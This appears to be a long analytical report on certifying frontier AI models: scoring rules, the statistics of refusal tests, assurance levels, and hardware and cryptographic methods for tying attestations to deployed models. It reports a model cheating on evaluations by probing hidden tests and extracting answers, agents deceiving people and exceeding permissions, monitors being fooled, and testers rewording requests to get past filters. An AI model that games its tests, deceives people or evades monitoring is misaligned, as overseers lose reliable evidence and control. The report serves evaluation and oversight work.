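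Even an accurate result can mislead if the certificate leaves out how the evaluator scored it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, using a standard set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in its early submissions to learn about the secret tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

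METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

All three figures come from the same runs, so a certificate could truthfully report any of them. The best choice depends on what the reader wants to know. A manager who wants Sol to write software should use the lowest figure, since cheating produces no useful work. Someone worried about AI agents escaping their test environments has reason to look at the successful cheating too, because skill at finding holes in a test could help an agent escape. The evaluator should fix the scoring rule before the test and print it beside the result, so that a developer can't advertise 270 hours to customers and quote 11.3 hours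 to a regulator.

The certificate should also include the instructions the model received, because METR thinks that these and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Even with a fixed rule, the measurement would have been shaky. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. The problem remains. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

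METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably right, but a certificate should list evidence supplied by the developer separately from what the evaluator measured.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

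If Tern breaks into a test network once without help, the evaluator can attest that Tern can do it. The evaluator only has to check that the success was genuine. For this reason, Sol's 270 hours is not a lower bound on its skill at writing software.

If Tern fails, the evaluator has learned only that Tern failed with those instructions, those tools and that much time. A test therefore gives a lower bound on ability. Tern can do at least as much as it did in its best genuine attempt, and perhaps a lot more.

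Suppose Tern succeeds in 5 per cent of its break-in attempts. An evaluator who gave it ten attempts would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.95¹⁰). The evaluator would need 59 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. A criminal with a stolen credit card could run a thousand attempts, so an evaluator with a small computing budget may report that Tern lacks an ability that criminals will discover in a day.

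Better elicitation can also raise the bound, as OpenAI's memory features did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. How much elicitation evaluators can do depends on their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain how limited access makes evaluators miss dangerous abilities. If evaluators can test only the commercial product, its filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits may leave them with too few results for reliable statistics. A version of the model that does not refuse requests helps with the filters. Reading the model's reasoning helps evaluators tell whether the model cannot do a task or is declining to.

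Evaluators need time to write tests for the particular model, fix the ones that do not work and run them again. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can also repeat a test whose result looks suspicious, which may show that it was a false alarm.

There is also the general problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

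An evaluator can therefore attest that a described effort to make Tern break into an office network failed, but cannot prove that Tern is unable to do it. The claim is stronger if Tern also fails at a much easier step that every break-in requires, such as working out which machines are on the network. If Tern still cannot do that after weeks of elicitation, a slightly better elicitation technique is unlikely to make it capable of a full break-in. If Tern completed nine out of ten steps, the evaluator should not attest that it is unable to break in.

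### What a thousand clean trials prove

Suppose an evaluator sends Tern 1,000 hacking requests and Tern refuses them all. The evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that Tern's failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the 299 refusals earlier (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

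If Tern received a million comparable requests a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would allow about 3,000 failures a day. To support a limit of one failure a day at that volume, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator wrote 20 requests and produced 50 paraphrases of each, and Tern responds the same way to every paraphrase of a request, the evaluator has only 20 independent trials. The limit then rises from 0.3 per cent to about 14 per cent. Evaluators who generate their test requests automatically should be especially careful not to count such paraphrases as independent trials.

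A bigger problem is that attackers choose their own requests. Suppose one wording in a million gets past Tern's filter. A random sample of 1,000 has about one chance in a thousand of including it. But attackers can search for that wording systematically, and whoever finds it can reuse it and post it on a forum. Tern's failure rate may then be close to 100 per cent among people who have read the post, although the evaluator's figure is still correct for the average request.

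Attackers can also keep trying. If every request had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of getting through, someone who sent 1,000 of them would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time. The evaluator's reassuring result therefore doesn't rule out that a persistent attacker is likely to succeed.

To learn whether safeguards hold, an evaluator has to attack them and report how much effort it took to get through. METR did this in early 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to *Progress Report March* (2026), a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would cover a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for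 current models.

So the same safeguard was weak against a person who could think in private and much stronger against a model that has to reason in writing. An attestation about safeguards should specify the kind of attacker they were tested against. An evaluator can already report that "two experienced testers with customer accounts attacked Tern's filters for ten days and got through on the sixth," which is more useful than a refusal rate.

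An attestation should also name the traffic that the safeguard covers. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, however, it did not run these filters on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An evaluator who tested only the public service could have truthfully attested that the filters worked without learning of this gap.

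### Is overall risk below a threshold?

A claim about overall risk combines several uncertain findings. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing three things: whether a developer's own incidents show misaligned behaviour, and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour; whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without getting caught; and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

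Good behaviour is hard to interpret in such an assessment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour requires deep access to the company's internal systems, and METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot do it.

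A threshold can cause problems even if it includes a number. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating research is the cause, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

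METR's estimate of 1.9 for the growth in Anthropic's test scores has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range includes the threshold of 2, so the estimate cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which supports the second condition. Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is based on the redacted report. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

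An evaluator who had to sign "below the threshold" or "above the threshold" would overstate the evidence either way. A better rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would get the attestation only if the whole interval were below the threshold. Under that rule, METR's estimate would not have supported an attestation that Anthropic was below 2.

Thresholds expressed in words are even harder to certify. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Two careful evaluators could choose different ratings from the same evidence unless the developer had defined the boundary between "very low" and "low" beforehand.

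### Building a case or criticising the developer's

METR has assessed overall risk in two ways. For the Frontier Risk Report, it gathered evidence on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and built its own argument. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it started from the company's argument and checked whether that argument was sound.

METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. To assess means, METR used six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack its own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

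The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

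This approach lets an evaluator look for dangers that the developer has not written about. The report covered a fixed period, from mid-February to mid-March. When the concern is misalignment, METR considers such periodic assessments of companies much more promising than assessing each model at its release.

But the report would have been little help to the bank as a certificate. METR drew one conclusion about agents at all four companies and tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a customer could not tell whether one was much worse than the rest. METR also expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months, so its conclusion was already going out of date when it published the report in May.

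Reviewing a developer's case is usually quicker, and how much it can establish depends on what the reviewer sees. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurements and confidential evidence from Anthropic as well as published sources. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot tell whether the facts are right or what the company left out.

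A critical review can also leave the main question open. Anthropic argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. A poorly supported conclusion may still be true, so this finding does not show that the risk was high.

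In November METR combined the two approaches. It reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August report, but this time it had also spent 11 weeks investigating the subject itself, so it could judge the risk as well as the report's argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

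An evaluator should therefore attest to overall risk only if it has built an independent case. Reviewing the developer's argument is still useful, because it is cheaper and requires the developer to put its reasoning in writing, where others can challenge it. But the evaluator should describe the result as a review of that argument.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a certificate also need to know how thorough the evaluation was. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this on a common scale.

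| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | What an auditor might say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through an online interface, with filters on or off; a little internal information | One system | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that it reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | One or more systems and wider company practice | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules this time |
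| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything about every model, and authority to examine any decision | The whole company, unless excluded | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | The whole company, including its hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

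At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. They can notice dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They cannot detect deliberate concealment, and may miss abilities that only appear with sophisticated elicitation. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit.

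AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They could catch a company that publishes only its favourable test results or ignores its own rules. But they examine only samples, so a company could still hide a problem elsewhere. AAL-3 would expose most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for situations where the parties assume the company will cheat if it can, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

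The levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that Ardley's safeguards are very poor. Companies will probably advertise the level, as vendors do with Common Criteria levels, so a certificate should always state the conclusion alongside it.

Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of internal records and interviews, but it arguably fell short of an AAL-2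 audit because it investigated one question rather than the company's safety practices in general.

An evaluator can currently report what an AAL-1 audit found and sometimes part of what AAL-2 would cover. No one can yet attest that a determined developer has not deceived the auditors.

### Access levels and the risks of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a separate scale that covers only access. At AL1, evaluators send requests to the model and read the answers, with minimal information about how it works. At AL2, they also see some of its internal activity and get substantial information about it. At AL3, they can examine everything, retrain the model and read comprehensive documentation. The ALs are easy to confuse with the AALs, but they don't measure how much confidence readers should have in a result, since an evaluator with AL3 access could still do a careless job.

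The scale is partly an answer to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. The Code's wording allows for best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for minor updates or models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in ability and AL3 for step changes. This is sensible but slightly circular, because Ardley may think an update is minor only because nobody has looked inside the model, and an evaluator would need deeper access to find out otherwise.

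Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. Someone who can see the exact probabilities a model assigns to each next word may be able to work out details of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, organise such worries in a matrix. It came out of a project at RUSI, a British defence and security institute, that Google supported and that drew on 39 experts. The matrix sets six types of access, from sending requests to using the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

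- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

The researchers give each combination a rough severity rating, propose protections for each risk, and assign those protections to the developer, the evaluator or both. This makes a refusal easier to challenge, because an evaluator can answer a specific risk more easily than a general appeal to "security". If Ardley will not show an evaluator Tern's internals because someone might steal the model, they can discuss protections, such as letting the evaluator run analyses on Ardley's computers without copying the weights.

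Companies will still refuse some requests for access, and the certificate should record these refusals. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For instance, if Ardley kept its filter logs secret for no good reason, the evaluator should not assume that the filter ran all month.

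### A certificate for one narrow claim

Suppose an evaluator agrees to test Ardley's original claim about Tern's refusals. A good certificate might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Tern's public chat service from 2 to 27 November 2026, including its system prompt, filters and routing rules; an annex identifies each file by its hash |
| Criteria | Tern refuses at least 99 per cent of single requests, in English, for help breaking into other people's computers; a reply fails if two of three graders find a usable step in it |
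| Access | Customer accounts that Ardley could not recognise, plus the system prompt and filter settings; no access to the weights; 20 business days |
| Method | The evaluator drew 1,000 requests at random from a secret pool of 20,000 different requests and sent each one once |
| Result | Tern refused 996 requests and failed on 4 |
| Confidence | 95 per cent confidence that Tern would refuse at least 99 per cent of requests from the pool |
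| Exclusions | Repeated or reworded requests, other languages, uploaded files, tools, internal versions and stolen weights; two testers who reworded their requests got usable help within three hours |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or any earlier change to the weights, system prompt, filters or routing rules |

A certificate for the weights alone would not cover the filters, much as OpenSSL's certificate did not cover the code that contained Heartbleed. Ardley cannot recognise the evaluator's accounts, so it cannot give the evaluator a stricter version of Tern than its customers get.

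The evaluator can accept at most four failures. If Tern's true failure rate were 1 per cent, it would fail four times or fewer in only about 3 per cent of such tests. The chance of five or fewer failures is nearly 7 per cent, which is too high for a claim at 95 per cent confidence.

This test is strict on Ardley. If Tern's true failure rate were 0.5 per cent, half of what the claim allows, it would still fail about 56 per cent of the time. It would need a rate of about 0.2 per cent to pass 95 per cent of the time. Sending 10,000 requests would nearly eliminate this unfairness, but three graders would each have to read 10,000 replies.

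The evaluator must also fix the number of requests in advance. If Ardley could ask for another 1,000 whenever Tern did badly, and publish only the best round, it would eventually get a certificate by luck. For the same reason, the evaluator should disclose any earlier attempts.

The confidence applies only to the pool of 20,000 requests. If those requests look nothing like what people send to Tern, the result is nearly useless even though the arithmetic is correct. The evaluator should therefore publish a description of how it wrote the requests, with some examples that it will not use again.

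The certificate lists the three-hour break-in under exclusions because it does not contradict the narrow claim, but it is the most important thing on the certificate. Ardley would probably want it removed. An evaluator that agreed to remove it would issue a true statement that it knows will mislead people.

### Would the certificate give false comfort?

Sceptics can fairly object that careful wording does not help if nobody reads it. Ardley will put "independently certified" on its website, and the bank's purchasing department will record that the requirement is met. The department may not notice that the certificate excludes uploaded files, even though the bank plans to upload thousands. The bank might then be less cautious than it would be without a certificate.

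Evaluators are also more likely to certify claims that are easy to test. An evaluator can count refusals in a month, but may never be able to certify that a persistent attacker will fail. If certificates become common, developers could collect a dozen about minor matters and look thoroughly checked while the most serious risks go unexamined.

The objection is convincing against a certificate that Tern is "safe", or one whose exclusions are in an annex, but it is weaker against the certificate above. Without that certificate, Ardley would still advertise its 99 per cent, and the bank would not know the scoring rule, the sample size, or that two people got past the safeguards in an afternoon. Readers who ignore the exclusions would be misled by Ardley's own advertising too.

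Evaluators can also control how developers use their names. The contract could require Ardley to print the main exclusion wherever it mentions the certificate, in the same size type, and let the evaluator withdraw the certificate if Ardley fails to do so. METR set a good example in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by warning readers not to treat the work as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

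Before adopting a certificate format, a scheme could test whether it gives readers false comfort. It could show the certificate to a few dozen professional software buyers and ask whether Tern would resist someone who kept rewording a request. If most answered yes, the format would need to change, for example by moving the three-hour break-in to the first line.

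## How to tie an attestation to the model people use

The evaluator's certificate covers the version of Tern that ran from 2 to 27 November. The bank reaches Tern over the internet and sees only its replies, so it cannot tell whether that version is still running. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that a dishonest provider could pass an audit with one model and then deploy another. An honest provider could make the same switch by accident if it installed the wrong file.

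Providers also have a financial reason to switch models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says that a customer may get a version that is cheaper to run than the one it paid for, and that the drop in quality may be hard to notice. Resellers make the problem worse. *AEX* (2026) cites an investigation that found 17 unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, and traced them to 187 research papers. Customers can test such a service by comparing its answers with the official model's, but the investigation found that a service could pass as the right model and still behave differently.

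### From a tested file to a running service

The simplest solution has four steps. First, the evaluator hashes everything that affects Tern's behaviour: the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and tool settings. It puts these hashes in a list and hashes the list. Changing one bit of any file changes the combined hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

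Weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so it helps to hash them in blocks. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, hashes the blocks, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until a single "root" hash remains. Anyone can repeat this if the weights are public. Outsiders can guess the contents of a very short file from its hash. If Ardley hashed a filter threshold of 0.85 on its own, an outsider could hash every number from 0.01 to 0.99 and see which one matched. Ardley can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

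Next, the evaluator adds a digital signature to the certificate and the combined hash. Only the evaluator's private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If Ardley changed "996 requests" to "1,000 requests", the check would fail. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be wrong.

The evaluator then publishes the signed certificate in an append-only log, a public record that people can add to but not delete from. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so removing an old entry would break the chain of hashes. Without a log, Ardley could show the bank one certificate and a regulator another. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a scheme for services that pass requests on to AI models, in which customers' software rejects a log that has been rolled back or split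 into conflicting versions.

Finally, the running service has to prove that it loaded the files on the list. Ardley runs Tern in a TEE, a protected area of a processor, and loads Tern's files with software that anyone can inspect. The processor hashes this software as it starts, and the software hashes the files. The processor then signs both hashes in a hardware attestation. The bank's computer checks the signature and looks up Tern's hash in the log.

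The bank's computer should also send a random number for the processor to include in the hardware attestation, so that Ardley cannot reuse an old one. It should then encrypt its requests so that only that TEE can decrypt them. Otherwise, Ardley could get the hardware attestation from one server and answer the bank from another.

The hash would mean little without the certificate. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that when software is secret, a hardware attestation normally shows a customer only that something with a particular hash is running.

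These steps leave a gap in the sample certificate for Tern. The evaluator tested Tern through customer accounts and never had the weights, so it must have got the hash from Ardley. It cannot know whether the file with that hash produced the replies it graded.

### Running the test inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, close this gap by moving the test into a TEE. Their protocol also deals with a lack of trust on both sides. Ardley does not want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator does not want Ardley to see the test requests, because Ardley could train Tern to pass them. Applied to Tern, the protocol would work like this:

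1. A TEE starts from public software and creates a pair of encryption keys. A hardware attestation shows that the public key came from that TEE.
2. Ardley checks the hardware attestation, encrypts Tern's weights and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with its test program and test requests.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sealed-off area, where neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the rest of the software, and calculates one overall result.
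4. The processor signs the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result, and the TEE publishes them in a log.
5. When Ardley later serves customers, another TEE fetches these log entries and loads the model. It shuts down if the model's hash does not match.
6. The bank sends an encrypted request and gets back a reply with a hardware attestation linking the request, the reply, the model and the test result.

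If Tern gave the bank a harmful answer, the bank could use this last record to show a regulator which tested model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's TEEs with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests: multiple-choice questions, news summaries and attempts to draw out toxic replies. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper gives the increase as 21.7 times, but that matches its figures for the same kind of general-purpose processor without a TEE. Using a TEE roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from using a general-purpose processor instead of a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that TEEs on graphics processors could reduce the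 total increase to about five times.

Even the prototype is cheap enough for testing. With 300-token replies, a test of 1,000 requests would cost about $17 and take 45 hours on one machine. Serving a million such requests a day would cost about $17,400 a day, compared with $360 on the graphics processor. Developers could therefore afford to run evaluations in TEEs well before serving every customer that way.

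These figures are for a model much smaller than the leading ones. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current TEEs are typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Commercial services exist for other models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TEE and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it is allowed to use. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype for signing a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights.

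The protocol works best for tests that a program can run by itself. No uploaded program could have replaced the two testers who got past Tern's safeguards in three hours, because they were improvising. They could still have used Tern through a TEE that recorded the hash of the version they attacked, but the evaluator would have had to vouch for their findings.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

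A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check that an answer came from a particular model without trusting any chip. For example, a model might consist of one secret number and multiply its input by that number. If the number is 7, Ardley publishes the hash of 7. When a customer enters 5, Ardley returns 35 and a proof that it knows a number that matches the published hash and gives 35 when multiplied by 5. The customer can check the proof without being shown the number.

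South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) did this with real but small models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their software translates a model into a long list of arithmetic conditions. The developer runs the model on a public set of test questions and produces a proof for each answer. Anyone can then confirm that a model with the published hash gave those answers. The developer can also hide the individual answers and prove only the overall score, which takes more work.

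South and colleagues measured these times for a single output:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Part of an image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

The language model took much longer to prove than the image generator, despite having fewer parameters, because proving time depends on the number of calculations. A language model also needs a separate proof for each token. At 46 minutes per token, proving a 300-token reply would take nearly ten days, unless several computers shared the work. Llama 3.1 8B has 32,000 times as many parameters as this language model.

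Later systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama 2 7B, a model about 28,000 times the size of the one that South and colleagues tested. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) says its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

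In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical, and reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one graphics processor. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company called these early results, had not named its proof system and had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the measurement. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) had called such proofs infeasible for large models, and in April Bicakci called them prohibitively expensive. The workshop account was more hopeful, describing real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, a scheme for attesting a large commercial model should not depend on zero-knowledge proofs.

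A developer does not have to supply a proof for every reply. South and colleagues suggest that it answer at once and supply one later if someone asks. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proofs only after getting the replies. If Ardley secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of requests, 299 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, by the same arithmetic as for Tern's refusals.

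Rounding complicates these checks. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so an honest server may not reproduce a calculation exactly. *IMMACULATE* therefore measures how closely the replies fit the claimed model over many requests. *TOPLOC* uses fewer resources. It stores a compact record of the model's internal activity, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs a copy of the weights, so for Tern the checker would have to be an evaluator that Ardley trusts.

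### A proven result on the wrong test

Hardware attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, but not that it was the right test. Ardley could write 1,000 clumsy hacking requests, train Tern to refuse them and publish a valid proof of a perfect score. South and colleagues concede that a verifiable evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. A model that recognises tests can also behave well inside a TEE and badly outside it.

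Imamura warns that a developer could run many tests and publish only the favourable results, each with a genuine hardware attestation. He recommends that customers decide in advance which tests they require. A scheme could also require the evaluator to record each test in the log before it starts, so that people would notice if the result never appeared.

A hash also does not show how Ardley made the weights. Aguirre and Millet built a prototype that records the code and data used for fine-tuning and links them to the resulting weights, but it did not cover training from scratch.

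### Trust in chip makers

A customer who relies on a hardware attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware and controls its signing keys. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, that company was Amazon, which also ran the computers. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated hardware attestations.

Ardley should therefore not host the machines that test Tern. Imamura recommends a neutral host and thinks cloud companies are natural candidates. Using one is sensible for a small developer like Ardley, but Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so neither would be a neutral host for tests of Claude.

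Evaluators could also run the same test on chips from two makers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat both. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in either chip could expose the weights and the test requests. The second chip is probably worth that risk for an agreement between rival governments, but one chip is enough for a bank that mainly wants to know whether Ardley has installed the wrong file.

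### Compressing the model

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. If Ardley stored Tern's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, the file would be a quarter of the size and have a different hash. Under a strict rule that the hash must match, the certificate would lapse, even if customers noticed no difference.

Schnabl and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 8, 4 and 2 bits. Among multiple-choice answers in the right format, the 8-bit version got 57.5 per cent correct and the 4-bit version 56.2 per cent. The 2-bit version did worse, mostly because it gave more answers in the wrong format. Out of 500 attempts to draw out toxic replies, 11 succeeded with the 8-bit version, 12 with the 4-bit version and 10 with the 2-bit version.

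This suggests that moderate compression usually changes little, but the samples were too small to rule out a change that matters. Twelve toxic replies in 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 4 per cent. Tern's certificate allows a failure rate of 1 per cent, so compression could push Tern over the limit and a test of this size might not detect it.

The protocol has an optional step in which a TEE compresses the model and signs the hashes of both versions, proving that one came from the other. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then test the compressed version and serve the full one, treating the result as a valid approximation. That may be reasonable for a toxicity score, but it is a bad idea when testing for dangerous abilities, because the full model may succeed where the compressed one fails. In their tests, the uncompressed model got 58.9 per cent of the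 multiple-choice questions right and the compressed one in the TEE got 51.4 per cent, although the two setups also differed in other ways. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities should test the most capable version that anyone can use.

### Adding a tool

Now suppose Ardley lets Tern run code and connect to other computers. The weights and their hash stay the same, but a model that could only describe a break-in may now be able to carry one out. The hash identifies only the model, not what *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) calls the AI system built around it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the difference between model and system can matter.

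Including the tool settings in the combined hash solves part of the problem, because adding a tool changes the hash. But many tools run on another company's computers. If Tern uses an outside search service, Ardley can hash the service's address and the instructions for using it, but neither changes when the service changes what it returns. Imamura describes a similar gap in ordinary software, where a program's hash does not cover shared code that it loads from the computer it runs on.

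The evaluator can test Tern with hostile search results as well as ordinary ones, which gives some protection against future changes to the search service. The certificate should also name every outside service that the hash does not cover.

### When to test again

How much re-evaluation a changed model needs should depend on what the change could do. A scheme that ignored small changes would miss dangerous ones, but requiring a full evaluation after every change would cause the same trouble that makers of certified cryptographic modules have with repairs.

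| Change | Effect on the hashes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New filter added, everything else unchanged | Combined hash changes | Release at once and log the change; run the automated test within two weeks |
| Filter removed or loosened | Combined hash changes | Run the automated test and repeat the attacks on the filters before release |
| System prompt reworded | Combined hash changes | Run the automated test before release |
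| Weights compressed | Both hashes change | Run the automated test before release |
| New tool or wider permissions | Combined hash changes; weights hash does not | Evaluate Tern with the tool before release |
| Weights retrained | Both hashes change | Carry out a new evaluation |
| Outside service changes | Neither hash changes | Repeat the tests at fixed intervals |

The first rule is lenient because a filter that can only block replies should not make Tern comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Ardley can therefore respond to a new jailbreak the same day. The evaluator should confirm from the files that Ardley changed nothing else.

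An attestation needs an expiry date even if every hash stays the same, because attackers learn new techniques and outside services change. Three months, as in the sample certificate, seems reasonable for a chat service but is probably too long for a model that can run code on a bank's computers.

The evaluator should withdraw the certificate if Tern fails a repeat of the certified test or Ardley hides a change. Nobody can delete the certificate from the log, so the evaluator would publish the withdrawal as a new entry. The bank's software should check the log for a withdrawal at least once a day, because a check made only at the time of purchase would miss later ones. If the software finds one, it should warn staff and, if the bank has chosen this in advance, cut off Tern automatically.

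Faulty hardware may also affect a certificate. Imamura explains that when a chip maker revokes a vulnerable version of its built-in software, hardware attestations made with that version no longer pass the check. Someone then has to rerun the test on a repaired machine. In the meantime, the evaluator should suspend the certificate rather than withdraw it, since nobody has found anything wrong with Tern.

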